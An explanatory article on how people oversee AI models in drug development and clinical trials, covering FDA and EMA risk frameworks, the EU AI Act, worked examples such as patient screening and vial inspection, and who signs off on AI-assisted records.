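# Human oversight of AI in drug development and clinical decision-making

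## What does it mean for people to oversee AI in drug development?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in drug development means that people monitor an AI model, judge whether its output is safe to rely on, and correct or stop the model when the output is not. AI models now help to choose which molecules companies test, find patients for trials and sort reports of side effects. A named physician, company or regulator is still responsible for the resulting decisions, and often did not build the model. On 16 November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, began using "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI in its new documents, but its older guidance stays as written (FDA, 2026).

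### The stages of a drug's life

The FDA describes five steps of drug development: discovery, preclinical research (laboratory and animal tests that answer basic questions about safety), clinical research in people, review by the agency, and safety monitoring once the drug is on sale. Manufacturing, which has no step of its own, runs alongside the others, since a company must make the drug for its trials before it makes it for pharmacies. The whole process can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

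In one well-documented case, AI was used to discover rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and has a high death rate. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how a predictive model identified an enzyme called TNIK as a target for a drug to act on, and generative software then designed a compound to block it. Getting from target to preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months, compared with the three to five years that a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, gives as typical.

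The same review reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The smallest gain that matters clinically is about 80 millilitres. A trial of 71 patients is too small to settle whether a drug works. The developer, Insilico Medicine, announced a larger, phase III trial in July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and had dosed the first patient by 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Other AI drugs have done worse. Bilodeau reports that a candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial.

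People overseeing AI in drug discovery have several chances to catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. A badly chosen target may fail in cell experiments, animal studies or a small trial.

AI can run laboratory experiments as well as propose them. *From Prompt to Drug* (Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi, 2026) describes ChemAgents, a group of cooperating language models that reviews the literature, designs an experiment, directs robots to carry it out and analyses the results. The FDA has also published a roadmap for moving from animal testing to methods such as organs-on-a-chip and advanced computer simulations, though not all of these simulations use AI.

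Once people start taking the drug, errors can harm them more directly. For example, a model can compare patients' records with a trial's entry criteria and propose participants. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use this to illustrate AI in trials but do not report on a working system. It is also the running example below.

The regulator also uses AI at the approval stage. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) relays from FDA leadership that the agency is adding a platform called Elsa 4.0 to application review and inspection planning, and advises companies to run their submissions through AI first. So one model may help check an application before another helps review it.

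Inspection planning also involves manufacturing, because the FDA inspects drug factories. A company might train an image model to detect cracked vials on a filling line and have a human inspector check the vials it rejects. For drugs already on sale, Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* lists safety surveillance among the FDA's uses of AI.

The FDA has also offered all its staff the option of using AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It describes such systems as having built-in guidelines "including human oversight", a phrase that can cover very different arrangements.

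### Who does the overseeing

The people involved fall into two groups. A technical team is the data scientists, engineers and statisticians who build, test and maintain a model. A clinical decision-maker is someone with authority over a medical decision, such as a trial physician who enrols a patient or a safety physician who judges whether a drug caused a reaction.

The technical team knows what data the model was trained on, how often it made errors in testing and what changed in the last update, but may know little about how a particular error affects a patient. The physician knows this well and can compare an output with the patient's history and symptoms, but cannot tell from one output whether the model is behaving as it did last month.

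Suppose a model screens hospital records for a trial that excludes people with failing kidneys. It reads creatinine, a marker of kidney function in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. When the hospital's laboratory switches to micromoles per litre, a healthy value of 1.0 becomes 88. The model treats this as severe kidney failure and excludes nearly every candidate. An engineer who looked at the incoming data would see the jump, but might wonder whether the hospital had started treating sicker patients. A kidney specialist would know that 88 milligrams per decilitre is absurd, but sees only the names the model puts forward.

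Drug companies do not always make it easy for these people to meet. Zhavoronkov and colleagues, who work for Insilico and Eli Lilly, write that the stages of development are largely disconnected, "each led by distinct teams", and that a single scientist often lacks the know-how to use all the software involved. They want AI systems to pass work to one another with far less human coordination. The delays they want to reduce are real. But somebody also reviews the output when one team hands work to another, so a company that removes the hand-off has to add that review elsewhere. The same article lists overconfidence, compounding errors and problems of ethical oversight among the limits on how much autonomy such systems can have.

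Regulators lean towards bringing the groups together. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten principles for AI in drug development. Jones Day's *Trump Administration Updates for the Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026) lists multidisciplinary expertise as one of them. Including both kinds of expertise does not settle who decides when the experts disagree.

### In the loop and on the loop

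With a human in the loop, a person must act on an AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match these arrangements to risk. They put a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high, as in patient screening, where a researcher reviews the model's selections against each patient's health, history and other medicines. Where the risk is low, they put a human on the loop. In their example, a model processes non-serious adverse events (unwanted medical events during a trial), handling most reports alone and flagging those it cannot deal with, such as when it is unclear whether an event is serious. The FDA rates risk by combining how much a model's output counts in a decision with how bad a wrong decision would be.

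They add a third term, human in command, for people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. Their clinical trial example is a model that predicts safety risks, with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. This is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop, since a person must decide on each recommendation in both cases. The term is more useful for the power to decide whether anyone should use the model at all.

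In both of the main arrangements, the model's output determines what the person reviews, so the person can miss what the model left out. A researcher who reviews the patients a model has selected does not see those it passed over, and a safety reviewer who handles flagged reports does not see a serious event that the model classified as trivial and did not flag. The obvious remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the rest, but this takes time, and neither term guarantees that it happens.

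### What an overseer needs

Putting a person in either position does not mean that the person can do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the job requires, using a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. A physician who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but the hospital cannot count on it happening again.

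They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The easiest form of oversight is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder, because the system gives no sign that anything is wrong. The hardest form is relying on the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so that the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

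An overseer first needs information. Signs of trouble have to reach the person in time, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A physician may not see a confidence score in time if it is three screens away, and may misread a well-displayed score that nobody has explained.

Overseers therefore need to be competent, which means understanding both the medical question and how the model tends to go wrong. Few people understand both, which is a practical reason for medical experts and AI experts to work together.

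Plans for human oversight can easily overlook how much time reviewers need. A reviewer who must clear 200 reports in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if the written procedure calls for a longer review. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets add to the effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong.

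Finally, the overseer needs the authority to refuse. This requires permission, including the system access to override an output or halt the model. It also requires standing, and Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as the independence to question and challenge AI outputs. A junior coordinator who is formally allowed to overrule the model, but has to justify each refusal to a manager worried about slow recruitment, has less authority than the formal rules suggest. Gaube and colleagues regard responsibility without the power to prevent harm as the most serious design failure, since it creates an illusion of human control.

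### The framework applied to patient screening

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle. People monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects. The cycle runs in at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases over days or weeks. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

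They worked through four examples: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. None involves drug development, so the table below adapts the scheme to a model that screens patients for a trial. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and an investigator is the physician responsible for it at one site.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | What they decide | How they can intervene |
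|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The investigator and site staff | Each proposed patient, against the full medical record | Whether this patient meets the criteria and can safely take part | Overrule the model, screen by hand, report the error |
| Systemic | The technical team with a senior trial physician | Selection rates at each site, how often staff overrule the model, shifts in the incoming data | Whether errors form a pattern, and how many patients it affects | Repair or retrain the model, restrict it to some sites, suspend it |
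| Compliance | The sponsor's quality and compliance staff, and beyond them the regulator | Audit records, incident reports, the version of the model in use | Whether the use still matches the trial's protocol and the law | Demand corrections, stop the use |

The creatinine mix-up shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. The investigator checks every name on the list and finds no errors, because every name belongs there. But other names are missing, and this shows up only in the selection rate, which is monitored at the systemic layer.

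The opposite error can also occur. If a model built for micromoles receives a value in milligrams, a patient with badly failing kidneys and a creatinine of 5 appears to have excellent kidney function, and the model proposes this patient for the trial. One such case among hundreds will not noticeably change any selection rate, but an investigator who opens the record should catch it in seconds. The engineers can repair the fault only if the investigator tells them about it. The framework provides for this by having overseers pass risks they cannot fix themselves to another layer.

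The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The investigator here both uses and oversees the model, which is efficient but leaves nobody else to notice mistakes the investigator makes when tired.

How much the framework helps in practice is still uncertain. The paper's completed template for its hiring example showed that it might be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible, a kind of flaw that is easy to fix at the planning stage. The paper tested whether people can use the template, but did not measure whether organisations that use it let fewer errors through.

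### Four kinds of accountability

Accountability, broadly, is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. People use the word for several different things, and arguments about AI in medicine go wrong when they switch between them. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The paper is about AI in clinical care, so it bears on drug trials only indirectly, but the distinctions apply there too.

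Suppose that the investigator in the earlier example missed the error and enrolled the patient with failing kidneys, and the drug did serious harm. Legal liability concerns whether a court will make somebody pay compensation or impose a penalty. Professional duty concerns whether the investigator met the standard that physicians owe their patients, and a professional body can discipline a doctor even if nobody has sued. Institutional governance covers the arrangements inside the hospital and the sponsor for who approves the model, who monitors it, and who can switch it off. Regulatory supervision comes from an outside authority, such as the FDA, that can inspect the site or halt the trial.

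The answers may differ. A sponsor can satisfy its regulator and still lose in court. A hospital can have a model committee that keeps thorough minutes while one of its physicians signs enrolment forms without reading them.

Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody has clearly assigned responsibilities, or in which the assignment does not work in practice, even if there are laws in place. Someone is still blamed in such cases, and Gaube and colleagues warn that blame can shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. In the kidney case, the scapegoat would be the investigator, who signed the enrolment form but may never have learned which units the model expected.

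## How is the amount of oversight decided?

Nobody can check every output of every model with the same care, so a company that runs dozens of models has to decide which ones need a physician's review and which need only an occasional look at their error rates. Regulators in the United States and Europe agree that a model needs more testing and supervision when a wrong output could do more harm. They differ on how to measure that potential harm and on which models to include.

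The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives a method for drugs. FDA guidance does not bind companies, which may take another route if it satisfies the law, and a draft does not represent the agency's settled view. The agency's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described the document as a draft at the end of June 2026, as did the law firm Covington on 24 August in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Its status after August is unconfirmed, so companies should check for a final version before relying on the details below.

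### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA asks a sponsor to establish a model's credibility, which means evidence-based trust in the model's performance for one context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. Because credibility applies only to that context, software that is good enough to help a physician rank patients by risk might not be good enough to replace the physician.

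The sponsor works through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including how staff will use the output and whether other evidence will count too.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

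Step 4 takes the most work. The technical team describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and explains where the training data came from and who labelled them. It then tests the finished model on data that were not used to build it, such as data from a different trial or hospital system. The team reports error rates with confidence intervals, which show how much less certain a good result on 40 patients is than the same result on 4,000. If a person will be in the loop, the FDA wants the sponsor to test how well the person and the model perform together, as well as how the model performs alone.

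The rating from step 3 determines how much of this the sponsor has to do. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on its list and more. It also expects the sponsor to set stricter performance thresholds for a high-risk model. Sponsors therefore have a financial reason to argue for a lower rating. The agency guards against this mainly by discussing the rating and the plan with the sponsor before testing starts, which it "strongly encourages" but does not require.

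If the evidence at step 7 is too weak, the sponsor can test more rigorously, add training data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. It can also bring in other kinds of evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. This last option may well be the most tempting, because it requires no change to the model.

The process continues after approval if the model stays in use. A model in a factory, unlike one that analyses a single trial's fixed data once, may run for years while materials and equipment change. The FDA wants the manufacturer to monitor such a model's performance, decide in advance what would trigger a retest, and repeat parts of step 4 after a significant change.

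### How influence and consequence make up model risk

Model risk has two components. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, and the FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The sponsor rates the two components separately, then combines them on a grid where the risk rises with either one. The agency provides no formula for this and acknowledges that the ratings take expert judgement.

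The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some had little risk of the reaction. For the next trial, the sponsor wants a model to sort participants into low and high risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those at low risk home after dosing. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

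Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial. If a vial is underfilled, a nurse may be unable to draw the full labelled amount, or may combine several vials to make up one dose. Either could lead to a medication error, so the consequence of a wrong reading is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before releasing it. Because of this check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

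How much protection the sampling gives depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a large batch and the camera system has missed every underfilled one. If 10% of the vials are underfilled, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. The chance is about 39% if 1% are underfilled, and about 5% if 0.1% are. The sample would therefore be very likely to reveal a serious problem with the filling machine, but would probably miss an occasional underfilled vial.

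The rating for influence depends on how the FDA's question for Drug B is read: "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?" If the question is about the batch as a whole, the sample provides strong separate evidence and the low rating seems right. If it is about each vial, the camera system is the only check on the volume of nearly all of them, and its influence is hard to call low. A sponsor can therefore change the rating by rewording the question in step 1, without changing the model.

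### Adding a physician to Drug A

Now suppose the sponsor of Drug A changes the plan. The model still sorts the participants, but a physician reviews each "low risk" result before anyone goes home.

The physician reviews every participant the model labels low risk. This is at least the right group, because it contains all the dangerous errors. A participant wrongly labelled high risk spends an unnecessary night in hospital.

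The consequence stays high because, as the FDA explains in a footnote, it depends on the question and not on how the sponsor uses the model to answer it. A participant who goes home and has the reaction is in the same danger whether or not a physician approved the decision. The physician can make a wrong decision less likely but not less harmful. By contrast, a wearable monitor that called an ambulance at the first sign of the reaction might reduce the harm, and a sponsor could reasonably argue that this lowers the consequence.

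Requiring a physician's approval appears to reduce the model's influence, because the model no longer decides alone which patients go home. But the FDA defines influence by comparing the model's evidence with other evidence, so the reduction is real only if the physician adds evidence of their own. A physician who reads "low risk" and clicks "approve" adds none, and the model's influence stays the same.

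Suppose the trial has 1,000 participants, 40 of whom would have the reaction, and the model labels 700 people low risk, including 8 of the 40. All 8 go home if there is no review, or if the physician approves every label. To find them, the physician has to review 700 records, which takes about 117 hours at ten minutes per record. Most of those hours will turn up nothing, so the physician might start skimming.

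Even a careful physician may not help much. The model probably missed those 8 people because their laboratory values looked normal, and the same values will look normal to the physician. For the review to be independent, the physician must be willing to disagree with the model, and it also helps to have information the model lacks, such as a note that the participant once reacted badly to a similar drug.

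Before the trial, the sponsor can test whether physician review reduces the model's influence. It could use records from earlier trials with known outcomes to compare how many dangerous cases are missed by the model alone, by a physician alone, and by both together. Some of the physicians could record their own judgement before they see the model's output. If the physician and the model together miss as many cases as the model does alone, the physician has not reduced the model's influence, regardless of what is written in the trial protocol. This is a natural way to carry out the FDA's request to test the person and the model together, and automation bias is a good reason to insist on it.

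| Arrangement | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, model alone | High | High | High |
| Drug B, model plus batch sampling | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug A, physician approves results without a separate judgement | Lower on paper, still high in practice | High | High |
| Drug A, physician judges independently | Lower, by an amount that needs testing | High | Medium at best |

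The ratings in the first two rows are the FDA's, and those in the last two come from applying its method to the changed plan. "Medium at best" follows from Drug B, where low influence and high consequence still give a medium rating.

A physician's review is also a weaker second check than the sampling in Drug B. A physician who has seen the model's answer may judge differently because of it, whereas the volume in a vial does not depend on the camera system. The FDA took the main ideas of its first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. Engineers can compare those simulations with bench tests, whose results also don't depend on the prediction. If the sponsor of Drug A could find a blood test that shows early signs of the reaction a few hours after dosing, the test would probably reduce the model's influence more than a second signature would.

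### What the FDA leaves out

The FDA's draft covers AI that produces information to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used for drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for internal efficiency, such as allocating staff or drafting a submission, provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

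The exclusion mostly makes sense for discovery because later tests and trials can reveal a bad suggestion, and the main loss is the company's time and money.

Excluding discovery models from the draft's scope makes less sense when their output influences later stages of development. For example, a model might predict that a compound will not harm the heart, and the company might choose the compound partly for that reason. If the company later cites the prediction to the FDA to justify doing fewer heart tests in the first human trial, the model is producing information for a regulatory decision and comes within the draft's scope. But the prediction might also just reassure the team, who plan fewer tests without mentioning the model. The prediction would then have affected the evidence without appearing in any document. Compulsory safety tests limit the damage, but they do not cover every choice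 a trial designer makes.

A company that uses AI to draft documents may have to do some oversight just to learn whether the guidance applies. Suppose a language model condenses 300 descriptions of side effects into a summary for a submission and omits two cases of liver injury. The omission could affect patient safety, so the use does not qualify for the exclusion, but the company finds this out only if someone compares the summary with the originals.

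A tool's effect on the evidence is a better guide to whether it needs to go through the seven steps than the department that uses it. Software that corrects grammar in a finished report can skip them. Software that selects, summarises or leaves out data a regulator will rely on should go through them, even if the company bought it to save time. The FDA invites companies that are unsure to ask early.

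### The European Medicines Agency's approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* covers both areas that the FDA leaves out. The EMA evaluates medicines for the European Union, and its committee for human medicines adopted the paper's final version on 9 September 2024.

The EMA considers the regulatory impact of AI in drug discovery low if a poorly performing model would harm only the developer. If the results become part of the evidence that regulators review, the company should follow the same principles as for laboratory and animal studies. In the heart example, the company would have to apply those principles as soon as it used the prediction in its application. The EMA also says companies should use AI to write or translate product information, such as a medicine's leaflet, only under close human supervision, because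 language models can produce text that is plausible but wrong or incomplete.

The EMA uses two labels instead of a grid like the FDA's. "High patient risk" covers uses in which an error affects someone's safety, and "high regulatory impact" covers uses with a substantial effect on a regulator's decision. A model that chooses doses in an early trial has high patient risk. A model that measures tumours on scans to determine a late-stage trial's main result has high regulatory impact. It might not endanger any participant, but its errors could lead regulators to approve a drug that does not work. The FDA would count both kinds of harm under decision consequence.

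The two methods can differ on how much the physician's review lowers the risk rating for Drug A. The EMA defines a high-patient-risk setting as one where errors have consequences for safety. Drug A meets that definition however many physicians review the results, although the EMA also recognises that the degree of risk depends partly on how much influence the AI has. Under the FDA's method, a sponsor might lower the rating from high to medium by adding a reviewer. Under the EMA's, the sponsor would probably keep the high-patient-risk label and have to argue about the details of supervision. Sponsors therefore have less reason to add a reviewer just for show under the EMA's method, though they also get less credit for adding a good one.

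Either label means stricter requirements for the company. The EMA may ask for the complete model design, the development logs and the training data, and it expects the company to test the model on newly collected data. The strictest rules apply to models that analyse the main results of late-stage trials. The company has to freeze such a model before anyone sees which participants received the drug, and the model may not keep learning during the trial. The EMA is more flexible about safety monitoring after approval, where a model that sorts side-effect reports may keep learning from new ones as long as the company validates and monitors it. For manufacturing, the EMA points to existing principles of quality risk management, and the EU has since drafted an AI annex to its manufacturing rules, Annex 22.

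The EMA does not insist on a human in the loop. It asks companies to write a risk management plan for every model, especially those that run without a human in the loop, describing how the model is likely to fail, what the consequences would be, and how staff would suspend it. However, the paper has no worked examples like Drug A and Drug B, and the EMA leaves more detailed advice on risk management to future guidance. As a result, the paper is clearer about what concerns the EMA than about how much supervision is enough.

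### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which covers human oversight in Article 14. A company that develops a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system has to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This legal duty closely resembles what specialists in oversight recommend.

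Most AI in drug development falls outside the Act, though. The lawyers Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou point out in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* that the Act regulates only a small subset of the AI systems in the life sciences, and that the EMA's paper addresses the gap.

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a use listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws in Annex I and needs an outside body to assess it. Annex III includes hiring, education and access to essential services, but not selecting molecules, analysing trial data or sorting side-effect reports. Annex I includes the law on medical devices but not the law on medicines. The camera system for Drug B checks a medicine, so the harm an underfilled vial could cause does not by itself make the system high-risk.

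The case of Drug A is less clear. The European Medicines Agency notes that AI used to manage an individual patient's care may count as a medical device. A model that determines whether a trial participant spends the night in hospital comes close to that description. If the model is a device in a class that needs outside assessment, it could be high-risk under the Act even though it is used only in a drug trial.

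The sponsor might then turn to the Act's research exemption, which covers AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model that only helps chemists choose molecules clearly qualifies. The Drug A model produces research data, but it also determines how closely staff watch a patient for the next 24 hours, so it is doubtful that research is its "sole" purpose. Sponsors of such models would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

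The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls this a significant postponement from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

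The amendments also narrow the high-risk category. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only automates a task or improves performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would revise the rules on medical devices and amend Annex I, the list of product laws.

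One duty relevant to oversight already applies, regardless of risk class. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, which legislators concluded was too burdensome for many of them. A drug company can probably meet the new version with a training programme, whether or not the physicians who take it learn to spot a bad output.

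### Software that advises clinicians

The United States has separate rules for software that gives doctors advice about patients. These rules mainly concern ordinary care, so they are indirect evidence about drug development, but a trial physician may use the same software.

The central test is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress amended in 2016 to exclude some clinical decision software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must give its recommendations to a health care professional and work from medical information other than images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

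One program might advise a lower dose because a patient's creatinine is high, and display the value and the dosing rule. A physician can check both in a minute. Another program might display "82% risk of severe bleeding", calculated from 400 variables, with no explanation. The physician has no way to check that number, so this program would probably fail the test and count as a device.

This is similar to the FDA's reasoning about model influence. If a clinician can check the advice, the software has less influence on the decision, and the regulator can be less concerned about it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, reports that the FDA has since relaxed its oversight further for tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can independently review.

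But the test covers only what a clinician *can* do, so a program that displays its reasons passes even if busy physicians never read them. In that case, it has as much influence as a program that displays nothing. Congress may have had little choice, since a regulator can inspect a program's screens far more easily than its users' habits. Hospitals and trial sponsors can observe those habits, and they should not treat a program's legal status as proof that their physicians are checking its advice.

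### The FDA's proposals for generative AI devices

The basis of an answer is harder to review when the software writes free text and may word its answer differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers medical devices, not evidence about drugs, but Covington describes its risk framework as conceptually similar to the grid in the drug guidance.

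The new grid keeps the consequences of a wrong output on one axis but replaces model influence on the other with the kind of activity the software performs. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels of activity. At the lowest, the software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the second, it directs an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care. At the third, it takes an action under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts entirely on its own. The consequences still matter a great deal at the upper end, where software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

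An AI tool can rank low on activity but high on influence. A risk score is at the bottom of the activity axis because it does not tell anyone what to do. But if a physician has no other information, the score may determine the decision, and its influence would then be high under the drug guidance. The FDA seems to have noticed a version of this problem. It is considering placing laboratory-type tests and measurements higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot verify the basis for the result. That would raise the rating, but it would combine how bad an error would be with how likely someone is to catch it, which are separate in the drug guidance.

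The third position has the same weakness as the changed plan for Drug A. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that more autonomous software gets less oversight and its wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm. This is right if the supervisor actually supervises, but a sponsor or manufacturer does not show this by writing "supervised by a professional" into its plan.

The FDA gives separate attention to software that patients use themselves. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such software may need tighter controls because people without medical training are less likely to recognise an error. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency is also asking whether the advice to "talk to your doctor" makes software less directive. A long conversation can also drift from general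 information to something close to an instruction, so a manufacturer that tests only single answers could miss the riskiest part.

The FDA drew on physician training for its approach to testing devices before sale. A device would first pass benchmark tests, similar to board exams, and then show in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. One option is to run it alongside normal care without acting on its answers. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, watch for declining performance, and have clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Periodic review by experts would be valuable in drug development too.

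The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, because in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to do this even where its own guidance allows it. The change would also shift much of the oversight work to the clinicians who review the samples, and they would need time to do it properly.

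Covington notes that the FDA has not yet specified how much testing it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to its three existing classes of medical device. The paper is for discussion only and changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants to use what it learns to inform future guidance. That guidance could take a long time. After the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the key guidance followed only years later, and until then manufacturers had to infer the agency's policy from its decisions on individual products.

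## Who signs, and what does the signature cover?

The amount of testing a model needs depends on its risk, but however well it tests, named people still have to approve the conduct of the trial, its results, the factory's records and finally the drug. Regulators wrote most of the rules behind these approvals before companies had AI that could draft a report or sort patients. The rules assign duties to people and companies, who keep those duties when a model does part of the work. The person who signs may know much less about the material than if a colleague had prepared it.

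### What an electronic signature records

Many of these signatures are electronic. The FDA's 1997 rule on them is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11). A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Each signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may use it. An AI agent therefore cannot sign anything, and a physician who gives an agent their password to clear a backlog breaks the rule.

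The stated meaning matters more when AI has drafted the document. Suppose a language model writes an account of a participant's liver injury and a physician corrects two sentences. The record will omit the model's part if the physician signs as the author, while an inspector will want to know who or what the author was if the physician signs as the reviewer. Part 11 also calls for an audit trail, a time-stamped log of how people create, change or delete records. It does not specifically require a company to log which version of a model produced a draft, or to keep the draft from before the physician's changes. A company that may have to reconstruct the episode two years later should do both.

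A signature does not prove that the signer read the document, but time stamps can sometimes show that they spent too little time to have read it. A physician who opens and signs 60 assessments in 12 minutes spends an average of 12 seconds on each. Part 11 makes signing quickly easier, because a person who signs many records in one session needs the full login only for the first and just one part of it, such as a password, for the rest.

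### Three kinds of approval

People can approve a model before anyone uses it, approve each output before it takes effect, or approve a decision based on many outputs. A trial in which an image model measures tumours might need all three.

| What the person approves | Example | What the signer vouches for | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model before use | The sponsor's quality staff approve version 3 of the image model | The model did well enough in tests for this context of use | Test plan and results, version number, dated approval |
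| One output | A radiologist confirms one measurement | The measurement is right for this scan | A signed entry with the model's value and any correction |
| A decision resting on many outputs | The sponsor's medical officer signs the trial report | The report is accurate as a whole | The signed report, the analysis plan and the data behind them |

Suppose the trial has 500 participants with six scans each, or 3,000 measurements, and the model gets 3% of them badly wrong. Whoever approved the model could have predicted about 90 errors but not which scans they would affect. A radiologist who checks every measurement might find most of the errors, but this would take 250 hours at five minutes per check. The medical officer sees a graph of average tumour size, which doesn't show any of the 90 errors.

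If the model's errors fall evenly on the drug and placebo groups, they mostly make the result less precise. But the drug might change how a tumour looks on a scan, so that the model measures treated tumours as smaller than they are. The errors would then all favour the drug, and the overall error rate wouldn't show this. The sponsor could check by having radiologists measure a random sample of scans by hand, without knowing who received the drug, and comparing the model's errors in the two groups. The medical officer can't do this while reading the report, but should at least confirm before signing that somebody did.

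### Signatures in a clinical trial

Two sets of rules matter most for a trial meant to support a US application. The FDA's trial regulations, 21 CFR Part 312, are law. ICH E6(R3) is a standard for good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements. The council adopted it in January 2025, and the FDA published it that September as non-binding guidance.

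The investigator signs first, on Form FDA 1572, which Part 312 requires before an investigator takes part in a trial. The investigator promises to follow the protocol, to conduct or supervise the work personally, and to report adverse events, all before any model has produced an output. Later signatures cover particular facts, such as that a participant met the entry criteria. Under E6(R3), investigators may delegate tasks but keep ultimate responsibility, and they endorse the data from their site at agreed milestones.

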